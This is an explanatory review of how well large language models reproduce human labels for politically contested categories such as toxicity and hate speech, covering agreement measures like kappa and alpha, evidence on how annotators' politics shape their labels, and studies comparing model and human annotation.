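# Language models as judges of politically contested labels, and whether matching them to annotator affiliation helps

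## What is a contested label, and what does it mean for a model to match one?

Researchers, online platforms and AI companies sort large collections of text by labeling each item, for example as toxic, hateful or misleading. A person who assigns these labels is called an annotator. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of this work because they are faster and far cheaper than people. Careful reading is enough to settle some labels, but others are contested, which means that careful readers disagree about them because their values or politics differ. When a model assigns a contested label, its choice will match some readers' judgments and not others'.

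Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Hope vs. Hate*, asked a Democrat, a Republican and an independent whether YouTube comments on US cable news coverage of LGBTQ+ issues were positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or irrelevant to them. One commenter thanked somebody for sharing an experience and added, "Your story highlights how messed up the treatment is for Trans people." The Democrat and the independent labelled this comment positive, and the Republican labelled it negative. A reader who takes "treatment" to mean how society treats trans people sees sympathy in the comment, while a reader who takes it to mean medical care may see an attack on that care.

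Most datasets reduce such answers to one aggregate label per text, by majority vote or, where the answers are numbers, by averaging. The vote makes this comment positive. The alternative is to keep the label distribution, which is the share of annotators who chose each answer. For this comment, it is two thirds positive and one third negative. In the same dataset of 3,750 comments, 11.3% received three different labels, so the vote had no winner, and Pofcher and colleagues left those comments out of their aggregate data. The outcome also depends on who the annotators are, since two Republicans who read the comment as the first one did would have outvoted the Democrat. Some datasets don't balance the parties. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) uses a set of social media comments whose annotator pool is 41% liberal and 27% conservative.

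Disagreement alone does not make a label contested, because unclear instructions produce it too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three political science PhD students apply identical written rules to texts from 14 published studies. For one of the hardest tasks, the researchers then rewrote the definitions and the rules for mixed cases, and agreement among the students rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the original disagreement on that task therefore came from the instructions. The experiment did not test the effect of the coders' politics, but *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) tested this directly on US election posts. Annotators further to the right chose "hate speech" somewhat more often and "speculation" slightly less often, so the direction of ideology's effect can differ between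 labels in the same set.

### How a language model assigns a label

A labelling request to a model contains much the same material as a codebook, the instructions social scientists give human annotators. The template that Nakamura and colleagues used has seven parts: a role for the model, the topic, a description of the study and its data, a definition of the category, classification rules, related keywords, and an instruction to reason step by step. For "negative campaigning", the definition covers criticism of an opponent's behaviour, quality or performance. The rules assign "yes" to attacks on an opponent and "no" to messages that only promote the sender, and they treat neutral mentions of an opponent as borderline. Even with these instructions, whether a message attacks an opponent can be open to argument. For example, one candidate in a laboratory election told voters that this was the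 best offer possible and that anyone who gave more would have to sacrifice themselves, "which they won't".

For the comment about trans people, a bare request could read:

> Here is a comment on a news video: [comment]. Is it positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or irrelevant to them? Reply with one of those four words.

A model in this situation is an unprompted model, in the sense that it has the task and the text but no information about the annotator. Affiliation prompting adds the annotator's party or ideology:

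> Here is a comment on a news video: [comment]. Would a Republican call it positive, negative or neutral towards LGBTQ+ people, or irrelevant to them? Reply with one of those four words.

Demographic prompting means mentioning a person's attributes, such as political affiliation, in the prompt. Kamruzzaman and colleagues use eight attributes for toxicity, including political affiliation, and three prompt wordings. Two of the wordings ask the model to predict how a person with those attributes would rate the text. The third tells the model to adopt the perspective of a persona, a described character with those attributes who need not correspond to any real annotator. They average results over the wordings, and they shuffle the answer options because models tend to favour options near the top of a list. None of the wordings guarantees that adding an attribute will bring the model's labels closer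 to those of real partisans, so this has to be tested.

The model's reply can take two forms. It can write out an answer, or a researcher can read the probabilities behind the answer. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it might produce next. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, list five answers as options A to E and end the prompt so that the next token should be one of those letters. They then take the log-probability ℓ of each letter and rescale the five so that they sum to 1:

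p(A) = exp(ℓ_A) / [exp(ℓ_A) + exp(ℓ_B) + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(ℓ_D) + exp(ℓ_E)]

and likewise for the other letters. One of their texts is a Reddit comment hoping for the end of laws on what women may do with their bodies. Asked how offensive it was, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama put 0.52 on D, the second most offensive answer, 0.40 on C and 0.07 on B. A researcher who kept only the top answer would record D and lose the near-tie. These numbers have the same form as a human label distribution, though whether they track how people actually divide is a question of calibration, the match between probabilities and the frequencies they are meant to describe.

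### What a model can match

A researcher can score a model against the label of one annotator, the labels of a group such as Republicans, or the labels of the whole pool. Suppose 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans label a post, and 40 of the Democrats and 10 of the Republicans call it toxic. A model that gives "toxic" a probability of 0.5 matches the evenly split pool exactly but misses each party by 30 percentage points. A second model, given the annotator's party, predicts 0.8 for Democrats and 0.2 for Republicans. It matches both groups, but its best guess for any individual Democrat, "toxic", is wrong for 10 of the 50. A third model that predicts "toxic" for every Democrat is right for 40 of the 50 but misstates the group, because it implies that Democrats are unanimous.

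The same thing happens in real data. Four men and four women rated the Reddit comment above. Two men chose B and two chose C. Two women chose A, one chose C and one chose E. On a scale from 0 to 1, both groups average 0.375, so a model scored on averages would look equally close to both, even though the men's answers cluster and the women's spread across the whole range. The most frequent answer overall is C, which only one of the four women gave. The groups here are defined by gender, since Occhipinti and colleagues have no data on politics, but the arithmetic is the same for party.

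*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that made two of these targets separate tasks. Teams predicted the pool's label distribution in one task and each annotator's label in the other, on four datasets about irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference, none of them political. In the paraphrase data, four annotators compared "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5 and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. Their average is 1.25, which is more than two points away from every annotator's answer.

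The rankings for the two tasks were largely similar. The three best teams all predicted individuals' labels first and then added them up, which suggests that knowledge of individuals helps predict the pool's distribution. Success at predicting the pool carried over less well to individuals. On the irony data, from 506 annotators, most entries predicted the pool's distribution better than a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer, but only the winning entry did significantly better than the baseline on individuals.

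Which labels a model should match depends on how they will be used. A platform deciding whether to remove a post needs a single answer, so an aggregate label may be enough. A researcher who wants to know how conservatives read posts about immigration needs conservatives' labels. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) take the second approach to politeness and offensiveness ratings, aiming to estimate how labels are distributed across demographic groups.

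### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

The simplest score is percentage agreement, the share of texts on which two labellers give the same answer. Say a model and a person each label 100 posts:

| | Person: toxic | Person: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model: toxic | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Model: not toxic | 5 | 60 | 65 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 posts, or 0.80. Some of that agreement would arise by luck. A model that handed out its 35 "toxic" labels at random would coincide with the person's 25 on 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875 of posts, and the two "not toxic" answers would coincide on 0.65 × 0.75 = 0.4875. Chance agreement is therefore 0.575. Cohen's kappa subtracts it and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

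κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.575) / (1 − 0.575) ≈ 0.53

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and a negative value means agreement below chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. A model that labeled every post "not toxic" would agree with this person on 75 posts out of 100 but have a kappa of 0.

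The measure of agreement needs a small change when answers are on a scale, since "slightly toxic" is closer to "moderately toxic" than to "extremely toxic". Kamruzzaman and colleagues use quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes a miss in proportion to the square of its distance. On a five-point scale, a miss of one step is penalized a sixteenth as much as a miss from one end to the other.

Kappa compares two labellers. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, and it tolerates gaps where some annotators skipped some texts:

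α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha also accounts for chance a little differently. Kappa uses each labeller's own rate of saying "toxic", while alpha pools all the labels and is based on how often two drawn at random would differ. In the example, 60 of the 200 labels are "toxic", so two random labels differ about 42% of the time. The observed disagreement is 20%, which again gives an alpha of about 0.53.

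Raw agreement and alpha can tell very different stories about the same people, as some of the tasks that Nakamura and colleagues gave their three coders show:

| Does the text concern or contain ... | Average pairwise agreement | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Fiscal policy | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Gun control | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Commercial issues | 0.90 | 0.37 |
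| Emotive rhetoric | 0.53 | −0.02 |

The coders agreed on 90% of the judgments about commercial issues and 72% of those about gun control, yet alpha was lower for commercial issues. Fewer than 14% of the labels for commercial issues were "yes", so coders who mostly answered "no" were bound to agree often. When labels are this skewed and each task has only 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha a lot. Neither coefficient compares whole label distributions, which requires a measure of the distance between them.

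### Agreement among people as the scale

Whether a kappa of 0.53 is good depends on how well people agree with each other on the same task. In the LGBTQ+ data, Democrats and Republicans agreed at 0.41, Republicans and independents at 0.40, and Democrats and independents at 0.48. A model that reached 0.45 against the Democrats' labels would agree with them more than the Republicans did. No model could score 1 against all three groups, because their labels differ. Across the 14 political science tasks, human agreement averaged 0.61 in the more reliable half and 0.28 in the rest, so a model with an alpha of 0.40 would be below the human average in the first half and above it in the second.

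Scores against a majority label have a similar ceiling. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) point out in *AltRA-Test* that individual annotators also depart from the majority, so even a human would fall short of a perfect score. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) built a statistical test on this idea in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. They set aside one annotator at a time and check whether the model agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person does, with a small allowance for the model's lower cost. If it does so for at least half of the annotators, they consider it a justified replacement.

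Their procedure needs the same annotators to label every text, which large projects rarely manage. Omar and colleagues drop that requirement. They draw three human labels for each text, swap one for the model's label, compute alpha with and without the swap, and repeat this over many random samples. The model passes if they can show statistically that the swap raises disagreement by less than 10%. If human alpha is 0.40, alpha after the swap must stay above 0.34. The test is unreliable when people barely agree. Below a human alpha of 0.1, even random labels begin to pass, and Omar and colleagues advise against using the test below 0.2.

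When labels are contested, whether a model passes can also depend on which annotators it agrees with. Omar and colleagues simulated two camps of annotators with different views and found that a model following the larger camp passed at high rates, while a model following the smaller one rarely did when the larger camp dominated the pool. Siding with the majority can even make a panel look more reliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) raises this problem for hate speech, warning that models tend to agree with each other more than people do and that researchers who rely on them may lose the human disagreement they ought to study.

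Running the test within each group reveals some failures that the pooled test misses. On a set of chatbot conversations that people had rated for safety, four models passed when compared with the whole pool of annotators, but only Google's Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups, which were based on age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. Human agreement on that dataset was only 0.20, the recommended minimum. Running the test separately for Democrats and Republicans would require at least three annotators from each party on every text, and Pofcher and colleagues had one.

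## How much do people's politics shape the labels they give?

Naming an annotator's party in a prompt can only help a model reproduce differences that exist between the parties. If liberals and conservatives label a set of posts almost identically, naming the party can help very little, however well the model imitates partisans. How much their labels differ depends heavily on what the posts are about.

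### Toxicity in general and toxicity about race

Across a broad mix of online comments, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' toxicity ratings is close to zero. For *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each of the 107,620 comments received five ratings. The researchers deliberately included many comments like those that had divided raters in a pilot, and all five raters agreed on only 15% of the final set.

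Kumar and colleagues then estimated how each recorded trait changes the odds that a person rates a random comment at least "moderately toxic", with the other traits held constant. Conservatives had 1.024 times the odds of liberals, which is not a statistically significant difference. Independents had 0.901 times the odds of liberals, a statistically significant difference. If liberals flagged 30% of comments, otherwise similar conservatives would flag about 30.5% and independents about 28%. Religion mattered far more than politics, as people who called it very important had 1.84 times the odds of people who called it unimportant, enough to raise a rate of 30% to 44%.

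The figure for religion is also a reason not to treat 1.024 as the whole effect of politics. Religious Americans are more often conservative, and the calculation holds religion constant, along with parenthood and opinions about who should deal with toxic content. The 1.024 figure therefore excludes any influence that politics has through those traits, and the raw gap between the average liberal and the average conservative could be larger.

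Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, separated posts by type and found much bigger differences. They asked 641 US annotators, 59% of them liberal and 29% conservative, to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for example "Where is white history month? Why can't I have white pride day?" Five were in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans. The other five contained swearing that didn't refer to any group. The table gives the correlation between conservatism and each annotator's average rating. A negative number means more conservative annotators tended to give lower ratings.

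| Type of post | Rated as offensive | Rated as racist |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| African American English | not significant | 0.08 (borderline) |
| Swearing | 0.17 | not significant |

These correlations probably overstate the effect on an ordinary label, because averaging five ratings per person removes much of the noise in single answers, and the researchers picked each post by hand to be a clear case of one type. Their second study was closer to normal annotation work, with 571 posts from existing datasets and 173 annotators. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives rated the posts in African American English as significantly more offensive and more racist than liberals did, but political leaning was no longer significantly associated with ratings of anti-Black posts. The well-known finding that conservatives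 see less toxicity in anti-Black language therefore comes mainly from five posts, although the second study had far fewer annotators and could have missed a moderate effect.

Specific attitudes predicted the ratings better than politics did. Sap and colleagues measured racist beliefs with a questionnaire about denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities. Scores on the questionnaire had a correlation of −0.57 with racism ratings of the anti-Black posts, compared with −0.44 for conservatism, and the correlation remained significant in the second study. Political affiliation may partly be an imperfect proxy for such attitudes.

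Conservatives sometimes apply these labels more often than liberals do. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations*, a 2023 study of misogynistic hate speech on Twitter, right-leaning workers marked 41.5% of tweets as hate speech in one phase, and left-leaning workers marked 28.9%. In another phase the figures were 68.1% and 45.4%. Right-leaning annotators also applied labels more often to the US election posts in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, where ideology made the most difference to the label "speculation", but only three of the 34 annotators were Republicans.

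### Threshold, target or definition

Politics could produce such differences in at least three ways. It could shift a person's overall threshold, so that a conservative might reserve "toxic" for extreme cases whatever the post is about. It could change reactions to particular targets, so that the same insult seems worse when aimed at a group the annotator sympathizes with. Or it could change what people take the category to mean, so that one person counts swearing as offensive and another counts only attacks on people. A model prompted with an annotator's affiliation could imitate a different threshold by raising or lowering all its scores, but it could imitate different reactions to targets only if it had learned which groups each side is protective of.

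A uniform threshold doesn't fit the results of Sap and colleagues, because the same conservatives who gave lower ratings to anti-Black posts gave higher ones to swearing. Opposite reactions like these might also explain why Kumar and colleagues found such a small gap. If conservatives flagged ten percentage points fewer of the anti-Black comments and ten points more of the vulgar ones, a dataset with equal numbers of both would show no overall difference. But the average would also be near zero if there were few differences to cancel, so the average alone can't show which explanation is right.

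The Measuring Hate Speech corpus allows a more direct test. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, had 11,143 US annotators label 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Instead of a single yes-or-no question, annotators answered ten, including whether a comment was insulting, whether it dehumanized a group and whether it called for violence. The researchers then modelled the odds that an annotator picks an answer k over the next milder answer, k − 1:

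log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, and δ is the difficulty of the question, which is high for the question about genocide because few comments call for it. The term τ_k adjusts for how rarely people choose answer k, and α is the annotator's threshold. A person with a higher α gives severe ratings less readily. Each annotator rated 26 comments, and the overlaps between their assignments let the researchers compare thresholds even between people who had rated mostly different comments. The estimates separated annotators reliably, so people differ in their general strictness, but this doesn't show whether strictness follows party.

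Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory*, used this model to isolate reactions to targets. They estimated α twice for each of 4,276 annotators, once from comments about white people and once from comments about Black people, and subtracted:

lean = α (white targets) − α (Black targets)

An annotator who is equally strict about Black and white targets has a lean of 0, however strict they are overall. A positive lean means the annotator gives severe ratings more readily when the target is Black. The median lean of Black annotators was 0.35, which multiplies the odds of a more severe rating by e^0.35, or about 1.42, when the target is Black rather than white. For white annotators, the multiplier was 0.97.

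Liberals also leaned further than conservatives towards severity about Black targets, and the difference was highly significant (p = 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵). The racial difference was larger, but it can't account for the ideological one, because being Black and being liberal were only weakly correlated in this dataset. When Sachdeva and colleagues compared comments about liberals with comments about conservatives, ideology again had a highly significant association with the lean, the clearest of the seven traits they tested. It had no significant association when they compared comments about women with comments about men.

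This pattern is good evidence that politics changes reactions to particular targets. It doesn't show whether liberals or conservatives are stricter overall, since the subtraction removes that information. The evidence is weaker because the annotators themselves decided which group each comment targeted. They agreed moderately about racial targets (an alpha of 0.67), and politics may have influenced those decisions too.

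The evidence that people define the labels differently is more indirect. One of the posts in African American English that Sap and colleagues used begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off" and attacks nobody, so anyone who finds it racist is unlikely to be reacting to its target. The researchers suggest that some annotators treat any mention of race as racist. In their larger study, conservatives gave especially high racism ratings to posts containing a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Similarly, the post "I got mosquito bites on my foot and they fucking hurt" is offensive only to someone who counts bad manners as offensive. Offensiveness ratings of such posts rose more with traditional values (0.25) than with conservatism (0.17).

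A direct test would ask annotators what they think the words mean and compare the answers by party. In a pilot with 225 usable responses, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is "toxic", "hateful" or "offensive", but did not break the answers down by party. About 19% of those asked about "toxic" mentioned profanity, as did 12% of those asked about "hateful". The pilot shows that definitions vary, but not whether they vary with politics. Reasons also varied in the main survey, where five raters who all considered a comment toxic gave identical reasons, such as insult or threat, in only 0.4% of cases.

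The model behind the Measuring Hate Speech results can't show whether liberals and conservatives define terms differently, because it gives each question one difficulty for all annotators. If the two groups understood "dehumanizing" differently, the model would absorb the difference into its other parameters or leave it as error. Overall, the evidence most strongly supports the explanation that annotators' reactions depend on who is targeted. It counts against the main explanation being that one side is stricter regardless of target. Different definitions are plausible, but these studies don't separate them from the alternatives.

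### From group differences to individual labels

A difference between group averages can be real and still predict individuals poorly. Assuming that a person matches their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In the second phase of the misogyny study, the average rates at which left-leaning and right-leaning workers marked tweets as hate speech differed by 23 percentage points, but rates also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 22.5 and 27.7 points. If both sets of rates were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen left-leaning worker would mark more tweets as hate speech than a randomly chosen right-leaning one about a quarter of the time.

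Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps predict individual labels. They used 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' data. Their baseline was a neural network with a separate output layer for each annotator, trained on that person's own labels. They then added layers shared by everyone in a group, such as all women or everyone aged 25 to 34. As a control, they kept these extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random, so that group membership carried no real information about the person.

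The group layers made no significant difference. The network was scored from 0 to 100 on a measure that balances performance on toxic and non-toxic labels. For men, it scored 68.0 without group layers, 67.7 with layers for real gender groups and 67.6 with layers for random groups. For women, the scores were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar. Orlikowski and colleagues concluded that how individuals label depends on much more than demographics.

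The experiment did not include politics, although the data record it, so we can only infer from other attributes what the results mean for affiliation prompting. The test was also a hard one, because it measured whether group membership adds anything to a baseline that had already learned from about 22 labels per person on average. Someone who prompts a model with "Republican" usually has no such record, and Orlikowski and colleagues accept that group traits can serve as a starting estimate in that situation. They add that their dataset covers toxicity in general, and that groups might matter more when the posts are about those groups. The findings on race and ideology above are consistent with that.

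Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, disputed the negative result, arguing that a separate layer for every annotator can't learn much from so few labels and that single traits are too coarse. Their model takes a combination of traits, including political ideology, education, age, gender, race and sexuality, and learns to place annotators who label alike close together. Its F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a model identifies the toxic or hateful labels, was 0.645 on toxicity, compared with 0.543 for a network with separate annotator layers. On the Measuring Hate Speech data, the scores were 0.725 and 0.608.

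This improvement may not come from group differences alone. Zhang and Çöltekin split the data by text, so nearly all the annotators in the hate speech test were also in the training data. A combination of seven traits can come close to identifying one person, so the model may partly have learned how particular people label. The scores also don't isolate the effect of politics, because the model received all the traits together. A fairer test of group knowledge would use annotators absent from the training data and add ideology separately.

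The objection is a good reason not to infer a particular Republican's label from their party, but it doesn't refute the claim that Republicans as a group label some posts differently.

### Which datasets record politics

Researchers can test affiliation prompting against real partisans only with datasets that record annotators' politics, and many do not. The released data from the larger study by Sap and colleagues include this information. *Testing LLMs' Sensitivity to Sociodemographics in Offensive Speech Detection*, by Draetta, Lo and colleagues, describes 627 texts and 184 annotators, whose politics are recorded on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A Brazilian corpus of Instagram comments about politicians, extended in *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), also records annotators' politics but has only two annotators. Kamruzzaman and colleagues list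 the attributes recorded in several other datasets.

| Dataset | What people judged | Politics recorded? | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity ratings of Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity | Yes | 17,280 annotators; five ratings per comment |
| Measuring Hate Speech, by Kennedy and colleagues | Ten aspects of hate speech | Yes | 11,143 annotators; answering was voluntary |
| Annotators with Attitudes, by Sap and colleagues | Offensiveness and racism | Yes | About six annotators per post, chosen for a mix of politics and race |
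| US election posts in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* | Hate speech, speculation and three other labels | Yes | 34 annotators, three of them Republicans |
| LGBTQ+ news comments of Pofcher and colleagues | Attitude towards LGBTQ+ people | Yes | One annotator from each political group per comment |
| Brazilian political comments | Offensive language and hate speech | Yes | One liberal and one conservative |
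| Sentiment data of Díaz and colleagues (2018) | Sentiment | Yes | Designed to study age bias |
| POPQUORN | Politeness and offensiveness | No | Records age, education, gender, occupation and race |
| ISEAR | Emotion | No | Records gender, age, religion, country, field of study and parents' occupations |

A dataset marked "yes" in the table may still be unable to isolate politics. The two Brazilian annotators differ in race and home region as well as ideology, so nobody can attribute their disagreements to politics alone. Kumar and colleagues collected five ratings per comment, which is enough to show how liberals and conservatives differ across thousands of comments, but not how either side divides over a particular one. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus is more useful for studying divisions over a single comment because it has a reference set of 70 comments with more than 200 annotations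 each. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses this set to evaluate language models.

The two largest sets both consist of American crowd workers' judgments of toxicity or hate speech in comments from 2020 or earlier. As Sap and colleagues point out, some older hate speech datasets used annotators chosen for their liberal views, so the labels can't show how conservatives would have judged the same posts.

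## How closely do models match human labels when told nothing about the annotator?

The first well-known results, from early 2023, favoured the models. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT's and crowd workers' labels for the topic, stance and framing of tweets and news articles with those of trained research assistants. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers'. *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* (Törnberg, 2023) found that GPT-4 was better than experts and crowd workers at inferring Twitter users' party from their posts.

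Neither result is much evidence about contested labels. A person's party is a matter of fact, and Gilardi and colleagues measured accuracy only on texts that both research assistants had labeled the same way, which excluded the ones they disagreed on. More recent studies include such texts.

### Fourteen political science categories

Nakamura and colleagues drew 100 texts from each of their 14 published studies and gave the same written rules to three PhD students and 13 models, released between May 2024 and April 2026. The texts include UN speeches, party manifestos, letters to newspapers and transcripts of Indian village assemblies. Each task is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. The table groups the tasks by how well the three students' answers agreed. Its second row leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest model, which did much worse than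 the others.

| | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a coder, 12 models | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Share of texts that split the coders | 19% | 37% |
| Model's agreement with one coder when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Model's agreement with one coder when the other two disagree | 0.66 | 0.65 |

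Models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. On the harder tasks, models agreed with the coders slightly or clearly more than the coders agreed among themselves. A model can do this without better judgement, by reliably choosing the more common answer. If 70% of people would answer "yes" to a text, two people drawn at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always answers "yes" agrees with a random person 70% of the time.

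The last two rows show that models and people have trouble with the same texts. With three coders and two possible answers, the third coder is always in the majority when the other two disagree. The figures of 0.66 and 0.65 therefore mean that the models chose the majority's answer on about two thirds of the split texts, compared with half for random guessing.

The models also disagreed with each other more on those texts. Nakamura and colleagues measure this with Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. In the easier half of the tasks, it averaged 0.075 when the coders were unanimous and 0.250 when they split, and the harder half was similar. A text scores 0.26 when two of the 13 models disagree with the other 11, so on texts that split the coders two to one, the models typically divided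 much less evenly than the coders did.

Specialists also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists with relevant expertise each labelled 20 texts from either the climate task or a task about World Bank loan conditions. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on the texts where the models disagreed least and 60% of the time on those where the models disagreed most. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and they propose statistical bounds that allow for it.

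Their experiment with a clearer codebook supports this. The task was to decide whether a Cold War policy document was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. The rewritten rules raised alpha among the coders from 0.27 to 0.64, and brought several models' alpha with the coders to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer rules. The coders' improvement is hard to interpret, because they had labelled the same texts before and one of them had written the new rules. A separate experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning crowd workers to the old or the new rules. Alpha among the workers was 0.05 with the old rules and 0.36 with the new, although each version had only about a dozen workers and 20 texts.

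Those workers were among 165 Americans who each labelled 20 texts from one task, half easy for the models and half difficult. On these texts, alpha with the three coders averaged 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers. The models came closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 tasks. The largest exception was the task of judging whether a Chinese state media video portrayed the West as dysfunctional, where the crowd workers reached 0.43 and the models 0.22. For gun control, alpha was below zero for both groups.

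The study's authors did the coding themselves, so they knew what it was meant to test. They drafted most of the codebooks with GPT-5.5, one of the 13 models, so the wording might suit models. However, the results were similar with rules that other researchers wrote. On sentences from British party manifestos, the best models agreed with the original coders (0.44) about as well as those coders agreed with each other (0.45).

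The more important limitation for contested labels is that the study did not vary or record anyone's politics. The crowd workers reported their age, education, income and news habits, but not their party or ideology. Three PhD students at the same university could easily agree on a text that would divide Democrats from Republicans, and the analysis would then treat that text as clear. The tasks limit this risk, though. For instance, the gun control question was whether a text discussed gun policy, and supporters and opponents of gun rights can give the same answer.

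### Harmful posts about the 2024 election

*Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* covers labels that depend more on the reader's judgement. The researchers collected 97,696 posts from X that contained both "election" and "2024". Six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Meta, labelled each post for conspiracy, sensationalism, hate speech, speculation and satire. A post could receive several labels or none. To check the results, 34 crowd workers labelled 1,000 randomly chosen posts using the same definitions, and the majority answer counted as correct.

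The paper gives the number of annotators per post as five in one place and three in another. Three fits the other figures, since 34 workers labelling about 88 posts each would produce about 3,000 assignments, or three per post, and the paper's statistical tests also use about 3,000. The "five" probably refers to the five labels each worker had to consider.

The researchers report an alpha of about 0.70 among the models and 0.62 among the people, but these figures average only the best-agreeing sets in each category. Across all batches, the crowd workers' alpha averaged 0.21 for sensationalism, 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire. Recall is the share of posts given a label by the human majority that also receive it from the models. The paper's introduction gives a range from 0.68 for satire to 0.90 for speculation, which is higher than the range of 0.49 to 0.85 for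 the averages over different three-model votes, shown below.

| Label | Average kappa between two people | Average kappa between two models | Kappa between one model and the human majority | Average recall of three-model votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Sensationalism | 0.23 | 0.60 | uncertain | 0.62 |
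| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Satire | 0.16 | 0.53 | uncertain | 0.49 |

Two cells say "uncertain" because the paper lists identical kappas for sensationalism and satire for all six models, almost certainly a copying error.

Speculation has the highest recall but a low kappa, because recall does not count false positives. Suppose people label 30 of 100 posts as speculation, and the models label 55, including 26 of those 30. Recall is 26/30, or 0.87, but kappa is only 0.37 because the models also flagged 29 posts that people did not. The real models applied this label to between 33% and 59% of posts, depending on the model.

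For every label, the models agreed with each other much more than the crowd workers agreed with each other. On hate speech, two models typically agreed at 0.62, but no model exceeded 0.46 with the human majority. The models may share an understanding of hate speech that differs from the crowd's, or the majority of three people who agree so weakly may be too unstable for any model to match closely. The data can't separate these explanations. Larger models didn't reliably match the crowd better, and on speculation the smallest Llama model matched it best.

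### What 34 annotators can show about ideology and party

The annotators also reported their politics, so the researchers could test whether their labels varied with it. Ideology was most strongly associated with the label "speculation", which centrists and independents used most. Being further to the right correlated only weakly with using a label, at about 0.14 for "hate speech" and −0.07 for "speculation". Nearly all the differences between groups were highly significant in chi-squared tests, which compare how often each group used a label with the frequency expected if politics made no difference.

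These tests treat the 3,000 assignments as independent observations, but they come from only 34 people. Someone who reads "hate speech" broadly will apply it broadly to all of their 88 or so posts. If that person is a Republican, their habit looks like dozens of separate pieces of evidence about Republicans. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such repetition inflates the variance of an estimate:

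design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of labels per person and r is the correlation between labels from the same person. With m = 88 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 87 × 0.2 = 18.4, so the 3,000 labels carry about as much information as 163 independent ones.

The paper doesn't report r, but dividing each test statistic by the design effect shows how large r would have to be for the result to lose significance at the usual 5% level:

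| Association | Reported chi-squared | Value needed for significance | Result loses significance if r exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speculation and ideology | 222.5 | 9.5 | 0.26 |
| Hate speech and ideology | 112.0 | 9.5 | 0.12 |
| Speculation and party | 89.8 | 7.8 | 0.12 |
| Conspiracy and party | 17.3 | 7.8 | 0.01 |
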